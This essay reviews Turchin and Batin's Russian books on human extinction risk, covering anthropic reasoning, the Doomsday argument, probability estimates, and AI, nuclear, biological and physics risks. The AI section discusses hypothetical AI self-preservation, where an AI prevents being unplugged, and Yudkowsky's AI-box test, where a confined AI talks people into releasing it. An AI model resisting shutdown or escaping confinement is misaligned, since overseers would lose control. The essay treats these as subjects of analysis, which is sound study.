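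Chains still matter, but this suggests that the later links need as much argument as the first, and that an author should look for a reason why recovery would fail in every region at once, such as a lasting change in the climate or a disease that persists in animals. Yudkowsky's warning about detailed stories also applies, because each added link makes a particular chain less likely than the disaster that starts it. But a very large number of different chains may lead to extinction, so even if each is unlikely, the chance that one of them happens may not be small.

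Turchin recommended other work, including *A Singular Chain of Events* by Tonn and MacGregor and Seth Baum's studies of double catastrophes. He also wanted to combine two ideas that people usually discuss separately. "Peak everything" is the simultaneous depletion of all natural resources, and the singularity, as he used the term here, is the acceleration of everything. He thought that together they would create a very unstable situation. He did not explain why, but a society running short of materials while its technology changes faster and faster would have less time and fewer resources to correct its mistakes.

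Researchers who study how risks spread through the global system, for instance through trade or food supplies, still have limited contact with those who study extinction. *Structure* was therefore an early attempt to connect the two subjects.

### Objections to the categories

Collapse is hard to leave off a list of extinction risks if it can be one step in a chain of events leading to extinction. The reader who criticized Turchin's typology in 2015 for mixing collapse with extinction gave resource depletion as an example of something that could not cause extinction. He also complained that a box labelled "disjunction" described a future he would welcome, and that the typology had no category for voluntary extinction. Another reader admired the typology as systematic and complete, but found some examples redundant or contrived.

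Turchin reasonably answers that such things raise the probability of extinction. But he meant his category of "second level risks" to cover everything that changes that probability, which taken literally would include things that lower it, such as good government or stores of food. A more useful rule would be to include a contributing cause only when the author can name the next step from it toward extinction. Resource depletion might qualify because it could lead to war between nuclear powers. Fascism might qualify in a similar way, but the author has to explain how, because fascism could be evil without contributing to extinction.

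The objection about collapse applies least to *Structure*. Because the book is about how disasters combine, it has to discuss events that leave survivors, which is reasonable provided that it presents them as steps toward extinction and not as extinction itself. The objection applies more to *War and 25 Scenarios*, whose title presents all twenty-six items as ends of the world, although the first, war, has so far always left survivors. A reader could easily conclude that each of the twenty-six is enough to end the world by itself. *Futurology* excludes mere collapse by definition, so it can include a collapse only as a cause of something worse.

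The complaint about voluntary extinction does apply to *Futurology*. If everyone freely decided to have no children, humanity would die out within about a century. The book's definition of a global catastrophe would not cover this, because no event would have killed humanity, even though the outcome would be the extinction the book is about.

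## How the books estimate the chance of extinction

Turchin's 2007 article starts from the observation selection effect, which means that people can count only the disasters that left survivors. Counting past cases therefore can't show how likely extinction is, though it works for most other disasters. For example, a river that has flooded ten times in a century is quite likely to flood again in the next ten years.

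The error can be large. Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of a thousand inhabited planets and leaves no observers on 90 per cent of those it strikes. Observers remain on 550 planets, 500 that escaped the catastrophe and 50 that came through it. Observers on only about 9 per cent of these planets will find the catastrophe in their past, although it struck half of the original thousand.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied this to asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Estimates of these risks rest on observed frequencies, so they are systematically too low for events so severe that no one would be here to record them. The bias is much weaker for smaller events, which leave both traces and witnesses, so the historical record is most reliable for disasters that could not cause extinction.

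### Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Bostrom looked for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. One motive for the paper was the fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a "strangelet", a particle that converts ordinary matter into a different form. The collider might also set off vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

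A safety report had concluded that if such accidents were possible, natural collisions of cosmic rays would almost certainly cause them first. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that we cannot infer that they are very rare from the Earth's survival for billions of years, because nobody would be alive to make that inference on a planet that had not survived. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years, a few regions would have been lucky so far, and their inhabitants would see what we see.

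One estimate starts with objects whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. If one had, its mass would still be disturbing the orbits of the others. Planets around other stars, and stars more than 10 billion years old, provide similar evidence. This evidence does not apply to vacuum decay, because light from the destruction would reach us at the same moment as the destruction itself.

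To estimate the risk of vacuum decay, they used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose decay occurs at random, on average once every τ years. The probability that a region of space is still intact after t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ is small, few regions last long enough to contain a planet that forms late, so almost all observers should live on planets that formed early.

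If τ is one billion years, for example, a region is about sixty times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than 5 billion. If τ is ten billion years, it is only about a third less likely. The time life needs to evolve after a planet forms is unknown, but it reduces both chances by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed by this survival factor. For each value of τ, they worked out how likely an observer was to live on a planet that formed at least as late as the Earth. They ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99 per cent and below 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent. For their main result, they rounded the last of these to at most one sterilising catastrophe per billion years, or a chance of about one in ten million per century.

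Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found a mistake in the first version. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he objected that most catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, can destroy a planet only after it forms. Early and late planets therefore have to survive for the same length of time before observers evolve, so the rate of these catastrophes cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. Vacuum decay is an exception, because it would also destroy the region where a planet was going to form. The extended version of the paper uses the date only for vacuum decay and credits Kent with spotting loopholes, so his main objection no longer applies.

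Kent's criticism of their figure for accelerators is harder to answer. They took natural accidents to be at least a thousand times more frequent than artificial ones, which gave an annual risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion. Kent replied that the factor was only ten on the safety report's most cautious assumptions, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion. He also denied that one in a trillion was "reassuringly small". Among the six billion people then alive, that risk amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year, so whether it is small enough depends largely on how heavily one counts the future generations who would never be born.

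Russian readers could find the abstract on the Kurdyumov website, which listed Bostrom and Tegmark as the authors. But the bound is of little use for estimating the chance of human extinction, the subject of the Russian books, because it covers only external events that permanently sterilise a planet. It excludes nuclear war, an engineered disease, and an eruption that killed every human but spared the bacteria.

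The bound limits what Turchin could infer from the selection effect in his 2007 article. Past survival may be weak evidence of safety, but natural sterilisation cannot be common enough to be a serious danger this century. Turchin reached a similar view in a later LessWrong post with two anonymous co-authors, writing that in most plausible cases survival bias shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves at least millions of years. He gave more weight to "anthropic fragility", the possibility that the climate is closer to a tipping point than its history suggests and that a small human disturbance could push it past that point. This is a later form of the second step in his 2007 argument, and a bound on natural catastrophes does not rule it out.

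### Methods in *Futurology*

In *Futurology*, Batin and Turchin put the limit of forecasting at about ten years. From 2012 that reaches only to 2022, while the book is about the 21st century, which then had 88 years left. They can consistently describe dangers beyond the limit, because saying that something is possible doesn't require saying when it will happen. But a probability of extinction for the whole century has to include a judgement about decades they thought nobody could forecast.

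The books discuss expert surveys, trends and induction as ways of forecasting. Induction, or reasoning from past cases, runs into the selection effect when the event is extinction. Trends are more useful. If the cost of making a virus falls steadily, an author can estimate when a small group could afford to make one. But the trend doesn't show whether such a group will exist, or whether its virus would reach people on remote islands. A survey can collect expert opinions on these questions, but the experts have no past case of human extinction to check their judgement against. A virologist also has no special knowledge of whether scattered survivors could go back to farming.

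The book also lists cognitive biases, a subject that Yudkowsky's chapter covered for Russian readers, probably in Turchin's translation. Knowing about biases may make people more careful, but it does not tell them how to correct an estimate. Some biases make extinction seem less likely than it is and others more likely, so a reader who does not know the size of each error cannot tell whether a given figure is too high or too low.

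Chapter 9 assesses three groups of risks: natural catastrophes, new technologies and unforeseeable consequences. Natural catastrophes are the easiest to estimate because geologists and astronomers have records of them, even if the worst events are under-represented. New technologies have a short record at most, and any figure for unforeseeable consequences would only be an allowance for what is unknown.

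### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument is another way to estimate the date of extinction, without considering its causes. It starts from our position in the sequence of all human births. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it, and John Leslie developed it in *The End of the World*. Turchin returned to it repeatedly and made a map of its versions for LessWrong.

The simplest version is a formula from the American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. He assumed that an observer sees a thing at a random moment in its existence. There is a 50 per cent chance that this moment falls in the middle half, in which case the thing's remaining life will be between one third and three times its current age. At 95 per cent confidence, the limits are one thirty-ninth and 39 times its current age, so if *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years old, it should last between about 5,000 and 7.8 million more years.

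The formula can also be applied to births. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses a figure of 117 billion people born so far. This gives a 50 per cent chance that between 39 billion and 351 billion more will be born. At about 132 million births a year, that would take between 295 and 2,659 years.

Under Gott's assumption, the chance that something ends before a given further amount has passed is that amount divided by the sum of it and the past amount. The result depends on whether the amount is measured in years or births. For the next hundred years, using years gives 100 divided by 200,100, or about one in 2,000. Using births, with 13.2 billion expected over the same century, gives 13.2 divided by 130.2, or about one in ten. The second estimate is about 200 times the first, and the formula does not determine which unit to use.

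Gott admitted that his formula does not apply at a friend's wedding, because the guests know they are at the beginning of the marriage. It fails whenever an observer has good reason to think the present moment is unusual. People in the twenty-first century may have such a reason, since they are among the first to have nuclear weapons and genetic engineering.

Leslie's version does allow for other knowledge. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that before considering birth order we give the smaller total a 10 per cent chance. Anyone who regards himself as a random member of humanity is a thousand times more likely to be the 117-billionth person if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. This raises the chance of the smaller total from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent.

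The standard objection is that this leaves out how likely the person was to exist at all. If we are a random selection from all the observers who might exist, a future with a thousand times as many people gives us a thousand times as many chances to exist. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) explains that the two effects cancel exactly, so the probability goes back to 10 per cent. A problem with the objection is that the same reasoning favours any theory that implies more observers, even before anyone has looked for evidence.

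The argument in its original form also fails if many civilisations exist. Short-lived and long-lived civilisations have equally many people in their early periods, so being born early does not indicate which kind we belong to. But a version of the argument still applies to civilisations as a whole. If most of them lasted a long time, the great majority of observers would be born late, so finding ourselves early suggests that few last long. *Universal Doomsday* finds that, for many reasonable starting assumptions, this supports only a mildly pessimistic conclusion.

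A commenter on Turchin's *doomsday argument map* found the cancellation utterly convincing. A reply, probably from Turchin himself, asked whether it also worked in ordinary cases. Someone who knows nothing else about people and learns that a stranger is 30 can sensibly conclude that people typically live for several decades, and with 95 per cent confidence that they live for less than a thousand years. But if the stranger is 90, Gott's formula gives an even chance of living to 180, which nobody believes, because we know how long people live. A sensible estimate depends mostly on this prior knowledge, as the physicist Carlton Caves argued in a paper that another commenter recommended. We have no such records for technological civilisations, so nobody can check the formula's answer in the case where it is most tempting to use it.

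In a later paper, *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin treated the validity of the Doomsday argument as uncertain. He used what he called a virtual prediction market of scientists to estimate a probability of about 0.4 that it is valid. He thought the strongest version compared us only with people who know about the argument, and that it predicted a high probability of extinction this century. This group has existed only since Carter presented the argument in 1983, so Gott's formula predicts that it will end soon. But the group could end without extinction if people refuted the argument or lost interest in it.

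### The figure of 50 per cent

Turchin explained his own numbers most clearly in 2015, when a reader asked how he had arrived at the probabilities for 2030 and 2050 in his typology of risks. He replied that extinction is a unique event with no observers, so a probability could only show how much one would bet on one scenario relative to another. He said his figures were "more or less arbitrary", but they had to show that the risks were high and growing and that the total was around 50 per cent. He took the total from other authors, citing Leslie for 30 per cent in 200 years and the British astronomer Martin Rees for 50 per cent in 100 years.

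By his own account, he chose the individual figures to fit the total, so they do not support it. The columns for 2030 and 2050 were also 15 and 35 years ahead, well past the ten-year limit in *Futurology*.

Turchin misremembered both sources. Leslie's 30 per cent was for the next five centuries. If the risk were constant, that would be about 7 per cent per century, though the figure also allows for most of the danger coming early. Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that our present civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. He meant the collapse of civilisation, which billions of people might live through. So neither author supports a 50 per cent chance of extinction this century.

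Bostrom's 2002 paper, which Turchin had translated, doesn't support it either. Bostrom thought that putting the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent would be misguided, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. But he called this a subjective opinion, gave no date by which the disaster would happen, and included outcomes in which people survive.

A total built from a long list of scenarios would still depend mainly on the author's first guess at the chance of each one. If each of twenty-six independent scenarios had a 2.6 per cent chance of causing extinction this century, the chance that at least one did so would be about 50 per cent. At 1 per cent each the total would be 23 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it would be under 3 per cent. Hardly any evidence could distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent for something that has never happened.

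Turchin later proposed an alternative to percentages. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2021) called probabilities problematic for existential risks because they are ambiguous and leave out some aspects of the danger. They suggested a colour scale modelled on the Torino scale, which astronomers use for asteroids that might hit the Earth. A colour has the advantage of suggesting less precision than "50 per cent", but whoever chooses it still has to judge roughly how likely the event is.

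### Later estimates

Turchin's total is much higher than the two overall estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh gives in his 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*. In a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, experts on global catastrophic risk put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six.

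| Author | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | Next five centuries | 30% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | No date | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | By 2100 | At least 50% |
| Survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 19% |
| Turchin, 2015 | Human extinction | This century, by implication | About 50% |
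| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Coming century | About 1 in 6 |

The survey's estimate and Ord's are close but not independent, because Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and people in a small field read each other's estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes both figures as subjective and says it is reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's. Ord claimed only to give the right order of magnitude, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high.

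Estimates of natural risks have a firmer basis. *Extinction of the human species* cites Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000, or one in 8,700 per century. Unlike Tegmark and Bostrom's bound, this estimate concerns human extinction directly, but it depends on a record of survival, so anyone who uses it has to show that the selection effect is small. The risk researcher Seth Baum also warns that it does not account for the weaknesses of modern civilisation, which early humans did not have. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, natural causes would contribute only about 1 per cent per century, so almost all of any total near 20 or 50 per cent has to come from human activity.

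That is also where the evidence is poorest. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) collects 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compares the methods behind them for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with few resources, and value to policymakers. A method that does well on one of these can do badly on another. Asking a few experts is easy and produces a number that a minister can understand, but the number's accuracy is limited by what the experts know.

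## Artificial intelligence beside nuclear, biological and physics risks

In *Futurology*, Batin and Turchin call the creation of a self-improving AI superior to humans the main question of their subject. The book's chapter on AI is about 28 pages long, roughly a tenth of the book. The chapter on global risks covers nuclear war, engineered disease, nanotechnology, physics experiments, natural catastrophes and unforeseeable consequences in about 14 pages.

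The amount of space given to AI is only a rough guide to how dangerous the authors thought it was. They also saw AI as a means to immortality, and self-improving AI needed more explanation than nuclear war, which readers already knew about. The phrase "main question" is better evidence, but they may have considered AI important partly for its potential benefits.

The ranking of dangers in Turchin's two earlier books is harder to determine. The title of *War and 25 Scenarios* puts war first, but a publisher of political books had an obvious commercial reason to put the most familiar danger on the cover. The title of *Structure* does not single out any danger, and a single ranking would mean less in a book about how disasters combine. Titles and catalogue records cannot show whether Turchin already ranked AI first in 2008, so the ranking in both books remains unconfirmed.

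Turchin's main source was Bostrom's 2002 paper, which he translated. Bostrom listed his "bangs" roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life from Earth, though he meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, ahead of an engineered disease. If Turchin had followed this order, he would have put AI below nuclear war.

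### From a thinking machine to a powerful one

*Futurology* addresses four questions in its case about AI: whether full AI (a machine that can do any mental work a human can) is possible, how self-improvement would give it power, why it is hard to make friendly, and what people should do about it.

The usual argument that full AI is possible is that the brain is a physical object that produces intelligence, and nothing obvious restricts this ability to living cells. Even if engineers could not work out how intelligence works, they might still copy a brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

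The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects this because he thinks human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can imitate. Few specialists accept his view, but it would block the argument if it were true. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them. Even if he is right, this would not block the argument, because a machine that plans and acts effectively could be just as dangerous without understanding anything.

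Writers of the period often tried to estimate when artificial intelligence would arrive by comparing computers with brains. Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take about 10^14 operations per second, and Bostrom used 10^17 as a more cautious figure. In November 2012, about when *Futurology* came out, the fastest supercomputer was Titan, in Tennessee, which ran at 1.8 × 10^16. That was about 180 times faster than Moravec's estimate and nearly six times slower than Bostrom's, and nobody thought Titan was intelligent. If Moravec was right, people still lacked the knowledge to program such a machine, and a graph of computer speeds does not show when they will acquire it.

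The idea of machines that improve themselves is much older than the Russian books. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The machines it designed would be better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He added that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

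Simple arithmetic illustrates Yudkowsky's comparison of a self-improving AI with a nuclear reactor. Suppose each improvement lets the AI find another one *k* times as large. If *k* is less than 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the first. The total is twice the first improvement when *k* is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9 and a hundred times when it is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

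The argument does not depend on an unlimited explosion, since a hundredfold gain might be dangerous enough. But nobody has measured *k*, and there is no reason for it to stay constant. It would fall if the easy improvements came first, as they do in many fields.

Some of the work may also be hard to speed up. If an AI could do nine-tenths of the research instantly, but making chips and running experiments still took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. An AI might find ways to shorten the remaining tenth, but that would require physical tests, which take time.

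The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection when he debated Yudkowsky online in 2008, the year of Turchin's first two books. He thought progress comes from many small improvements, which firms buy, copy and steal from one another, so one machine would be unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. If Hanson is right, AI could still change the world very quickly, but no single program could take it over. The disagreement is largely about whether an AI could keep its improvements to itself. The history of earlier technologies supports Hanson, though Yudkowsky could reply that none of them improved itself.

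An AI would also need a way to turn its intelligence into physical power. The best-known account of how this might happen was Yudkowsky's invented story of proteins ordered by post. By 2012 there was also a real case of software causing physical damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, had made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin at speeds that destroyed them. People had planned the attack, and it probably required detailed knowledge of the plant. Stuxnet therefore shows that a program can break machinery far from the people who wrote it, but not that a program could work out how to do this alone.

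### Why friendliness is hard

An AI could be dangerous even if nobody made it hostile, though many people at first assume otherwise. In an example from Bostrom's paper, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. It does this without hating anyone, because people are made of material it can use to reach its goal.

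*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues more generally that an AI will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is, by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is to play chess well has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it could then no longer play. This makes the danger depend much less on an unlucky choice of goal. The argument assumes that the AI pursues its goal consistently and without limit, and engineers might be able to avoid building one that does.

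Yudkowsky's chapter has an example of how giving an AI a better goal could fail. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, which would satisfy the designers' test for happiness without making people happy.

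He also retold a story in which researchers trained a neural network to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees. It did very well on photographs they had held back for testing, but failed when the American army tried it. The researchers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, because nobody has found the original study, but researchers have documented many real cases of the same mistake. The army knew what it wanted but got a network that did something else, whereas Hibbard's smiling-faces machine would have worked as designed.

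A superintelligent machine would probably understand what its makers had meant, but understanding a wish does not create a motive to fulfil it. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand his victim's wishes very well. Greater intelligence may not bring better morals either. Some philosophers think that sufficient reasoning leads any mind to the same moral truths, but it would be rash to rely on this, since the only minds anyone has observed closely share an evolutionary history, and very intelligent people have done terrible things.

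An AI kept on an isolated computer and allowed to communicate only by text might still persuade someone to release it. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 by playing the AI in typed conversations. Two people who had been sure that they would never release it agreed to do so. He kept the conversations secret, so no one can judge what persuaded them, and two volunteers are a very small sample. Still, the weak point in his test was the people, which better computer security would not fix.

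### What Turchin proposed

In his chapter, Yudkowsky classifies plans by how many people must cooperate. A ban on dangerous AI works only if everyone complies, because a single group that ignores it can cause the catastrophe. Other measures work if most people cooperate. Building a Friendly AI takes only one capable group, which makes it look far more practical than a ban.

Building a friendly machine doesn't solve the whole problem, because another group can build an unfriendly one the following year. The friendly machine protects people only if it can stop the other group, which requires something close to control of the world.

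Turchin's (2014) map of ways to prevent extinction, which he had improved by offering prizes, includes what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. One form of singleton on the map is a super-AI that prevents all possible risks and gives humanity immortality and happiness. Turchin hoped that such a machine might deal with every other risk on his lists, which no vaccine or nuclear arsenal could do. This hope explains better than any probability estimate why AI could be the main question of futurology.

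Bostrom had made a related point in 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If superintelligence comes before advanced nanotechnology, it can help people survive nanotechnology. Otherwise, they have to survive both without help. He concluded that the overall risk would probably be lowest if people developed superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. But haste and care conflict, and the argument gives every laboratory a reason to believe it should be first.

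A singleton could also stop progress permanently, which Bostrom calls a "crunch", or rule according to slightly wrong values, which he calls a "shriek". People would survive both, so a book that counts only human extinction will tend to understate the danger of a singleton.

The map also covered the opposite approach, under the heading "controlled regression". This included giving up dangerous science, an idea Turchin associated with Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who sent letter bombs to people connected with modern technology. Turchin also listed an ecological civilisation without technology, limits on people's intelligence to prevent dangerous science, and the use of a small catastrophe to avert a large one. Another entry was a world divided among several centres of power, though he noted this might make wars more likely. He thought people could pursue the best plans on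 his map at the same time until their later stages, and that the fallback plans gave only a small chance of survival.

Nearly all of this argument came from English-language authors. Good had described self-improvement, Yudkowsky had explained why it is hard to make AI friendly, and Bostrom had introduced the concept of a singleton. Turchin's main contribution was to list AI with the other dangers, where readers could compare them. English-language authors usually wrote about one danger at a time, and even in *Global Catastrophic Risks* a different specialist covered each one.

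### Nuclear war

*Futurology* cites Bostrom and Cirkovic's Oxford collection. In its foreword, Martin Rees wrote that tens of thousands of bombs were much less likely to devastate civilisation than during the Cold War, but that the global threat might have receded only temporarily. He added that more countries were acquiring nuclear weapons, and that the risk was growing that a few would go off in a local conflict or that terrorists would use them. He thought most people had been in denial about nuclear war while worrying about tiny risks such as carcinogens in food.

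*Futurology* deals with human extinction, a higher threshold than the devastation of civilisation that concerned Rees. Blast and fire would kill people near the targets, and fallout would kill many more downwind, but people in Patagonia or New Zealand would mostly escape. Nuclear war could kill everyone only through an effect that reached the whole planet, and the leading candidate was nuclear winter.

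In 2007 the climate scientists Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model to simulate a nuclear war that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the atmosphere. In the simulation, the Earth's average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8 degrees Celsius for several years and was still 4 degrees lower after a decade. The smoke rose higher and stayed up longer than in the simulations of the 1980s.

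In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman asked Oman how likely it was that such a war would leave no survivors. Oman put the chance between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, partly because people with only stone tools had survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Sumatra more than 70,000 years ago. Xia and colleagues (2022) later estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger. That would still leave roughly a billion people alive.

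If Oman is right, even a certain nuclear war would add at most a hundredth of one per cent to the chance of extinction. Nuclear war therefore belongs well below AI in a book with such a strict definition, though it would rank near the top of a list of things likely to kill any particular reader. Oman's estimate is only one scientist's judgement of the direct effects. A nuclear war might also destroy the institutions that restrain other dangers, the kind of connection that interested Turchin in *Structure*. Someone might even build a weapon to kill everyone. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned that hydrogen bombs could be designed to spread enough radioactive dust to do this, though no government is known to have built one for that purpose.

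### Disease and nanotechnology

Unlike a bomb, a pathogen reproduces, so a small group might use one to do far more harm than its resources would suggest. Bostrom feared an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. Infected people usually spread less disease once they are visibly ill or dead, and a long incubation period would give them more time to infect others first.

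Isolation is still a strong defence. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa turned ships away, and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where a ship from Auckland landed sick passengers, about a fifth of the population died. Resistance and changes in the virus also help. Rabbits still live in Australia even though the myxoma virus, which the government released in 1950 to control them, at first killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because a rabbit that lived longer spread more virus.

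Disease can nevertheless cause extinction. A fungus has wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians, partly because it survives in hardier species while it kills the vulnerable ones. This is a better warning than any human epidemic, although people, unlike frogs, can close ports to slow the spread of a disease.

Extinction by engineered disease also requires someone who wants it, or an accident with a pathogen almost as dangerous as one designed to cause it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that also had thousands of followers in Russia, believed that the world was about to end and tried to hasten it. Its members attempted several biological attacks in the 1990s, apparently without killing anyone. They then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Some people therefore do have the motive, and the main protection was the difficulty of making biological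 weapons. An author who expects biology to become cheaper and easier has good reason to rank this danger high, since that protection would weaken every year.

The danger from nanotechnology is similar, but depends on machines that do not exist. Bostrom imagined mechanical devices the size of bacteria that could feed on organic matter and copy themselves. He thought it would be easier to build a destructive version than a defence against it, so there would be a dangerous period before the defence was ready. Natural resistance would also help less than it does against a virus, because no animal has had to evolve a defence against a machine.

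Self-copying machines would release heat as they multiplied, so if they consumed the living world quickly, they would warm it noticeably. In 2000, Freitas calculated that they would need around 20 months if they worked slowly enough to add only about 4 degrees, which he considered close to the limit of detection. That might leave time for a response if one had already been prepared.

Drexler, whose book had made the idea famous, later played down the risk of it happening by accident. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular manufacturing does not require machines that can survive and multiply in the wild, and that nobody would build one by mistake. This leaves deliberate misuse, which Bostrom had ranked as the greatest danger. The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that machines could position single molecules freely enough. Nobody has yet built one that can, so Bostrom's ranking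 of nanotechnology now looks too high.

### Physics experiments

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva circulated its first beam on 10 September 2008, and newspapers around the world reported fears that it would create a black hole. Turchin's two earlier books date from the same year, when the subject was unusually topical. The subject also fits a strict definition of global catastrophe, because an experiment that destroyed the planet would kill everyone on it at once, including people on remote islands and in submarines.

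The probability of disaster is hard to estimate because, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), safety arguments such as the one from cosmic rays may contain mistakes. Suppose that a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but that one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand whenever the report is flawed, the flaws contribute a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nobody should therefore take a figure like one in a billion at face value, although this doesn't show that colliders are dangerous.

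AI had no safety report, and Yudkowsky had already explained why one could not be based on statistics or tested theory. This gap may justify giving AI more attention, since there is more to learn from research. It is a weaker reason for assigning AI a higher probability of causing extinction, because a poorly understood risk can be low or high.

A better reason is that an AI with a motive to eliminate people could search for survivors and change its methods when one failed. Smoke, viruses and radioactive dust spread without purpose, so they miss some people by chance. An AI might also use an engineered disease or nanotechnology as a weapon. Of all the dangers in *Futurology*, a hostile AI has the most plausible way of reaching the last survivors, provided that each step of the argument about its power is right.

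This also complicates any ranking of the risks. If an AI kills people with an engineered virus, an author can count the deaths under AI or under biology. Counting them under AI makes the AI risk look larger and the biological risk smaller, while counting them under both inflates the total.

### Dates for dangerous AI

Batin and Turchin's ten-year limit on forecasting left little room for a firm date for AI in *Futurology*. Turchin's later typology took its timetable from Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The 2029 forecast is still unresolved. In "Research acceleration", OpenAI (September 2026) reported a system that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction, and set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

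In 1993, Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By the end of that period, in 2023, no machine had surpassed people in general intelligence.

In *Assessing the Future Plausibility of Catastrophically Dangerous AI* (2019), Turchin argued that planners should care more about the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI than the average one. He put the earliest arrival 10 to 20 years ahead, roughly 2029 to 2039. His definition included limited systems that could help people develop other dangerous technologies. In "Path to Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI classed its model GPT-6 Astra at its own "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so his range may have been slightly late for that kind of danger.

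### The colour scale

Turchin and Denkenberger's colour scale is the clearest evidence of how Turchin ranked the risks after *Futurology*. The journal *Futures* published it in 2018, although a Russian repository gives the date as 2021. Each of the scale's six colours indicates how worried people should be about a risk and how much they should do to prevent it. AI is red, one step above nuclear war, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which are orange.

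Set beside Bostrom's order of 2002, the colours show how far AI had risen.

| Danger | Place in Bostrom's list, 2002 | Turchin and Denkenberger's colour, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of nanotechnology | 1 | Orange |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 2 | Orange |
| Artificial intelligence | 4 | Red |
| Engineered disease | 5 | Orange |
| Physics disasters | 8 | – |
| Natural disease | 9 | Yellow |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 10 | Green |
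| Global warming | 11 | Yellow |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Left out as too unlikely | Yellow |

The two columns measure slightly different things. Bostrom ranked ways intelligent life could end, and he included global warming only in its runaway form. Turchin and Denkenberger started from the probability of each danger over the next century, where an estimate existed, and allowed adjustments for severity and other factors. They also included disasters that would leave many survivors. Nuclear war can therefore be orange even if Oman is right that it would almost certainly not kill everyone.

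AI has the most severe rating, red, but the weakest evidence for it. The green rating for asteroids is well supported because astronomers can count asteroids. The probability of a catastrophe caused by AI comes from the judgement of people who study the subject, many of whom took it up because they were already worried. The red rating is therefore an opinion, though by 2018 many more researchers shared it than when *Futurology* came out.

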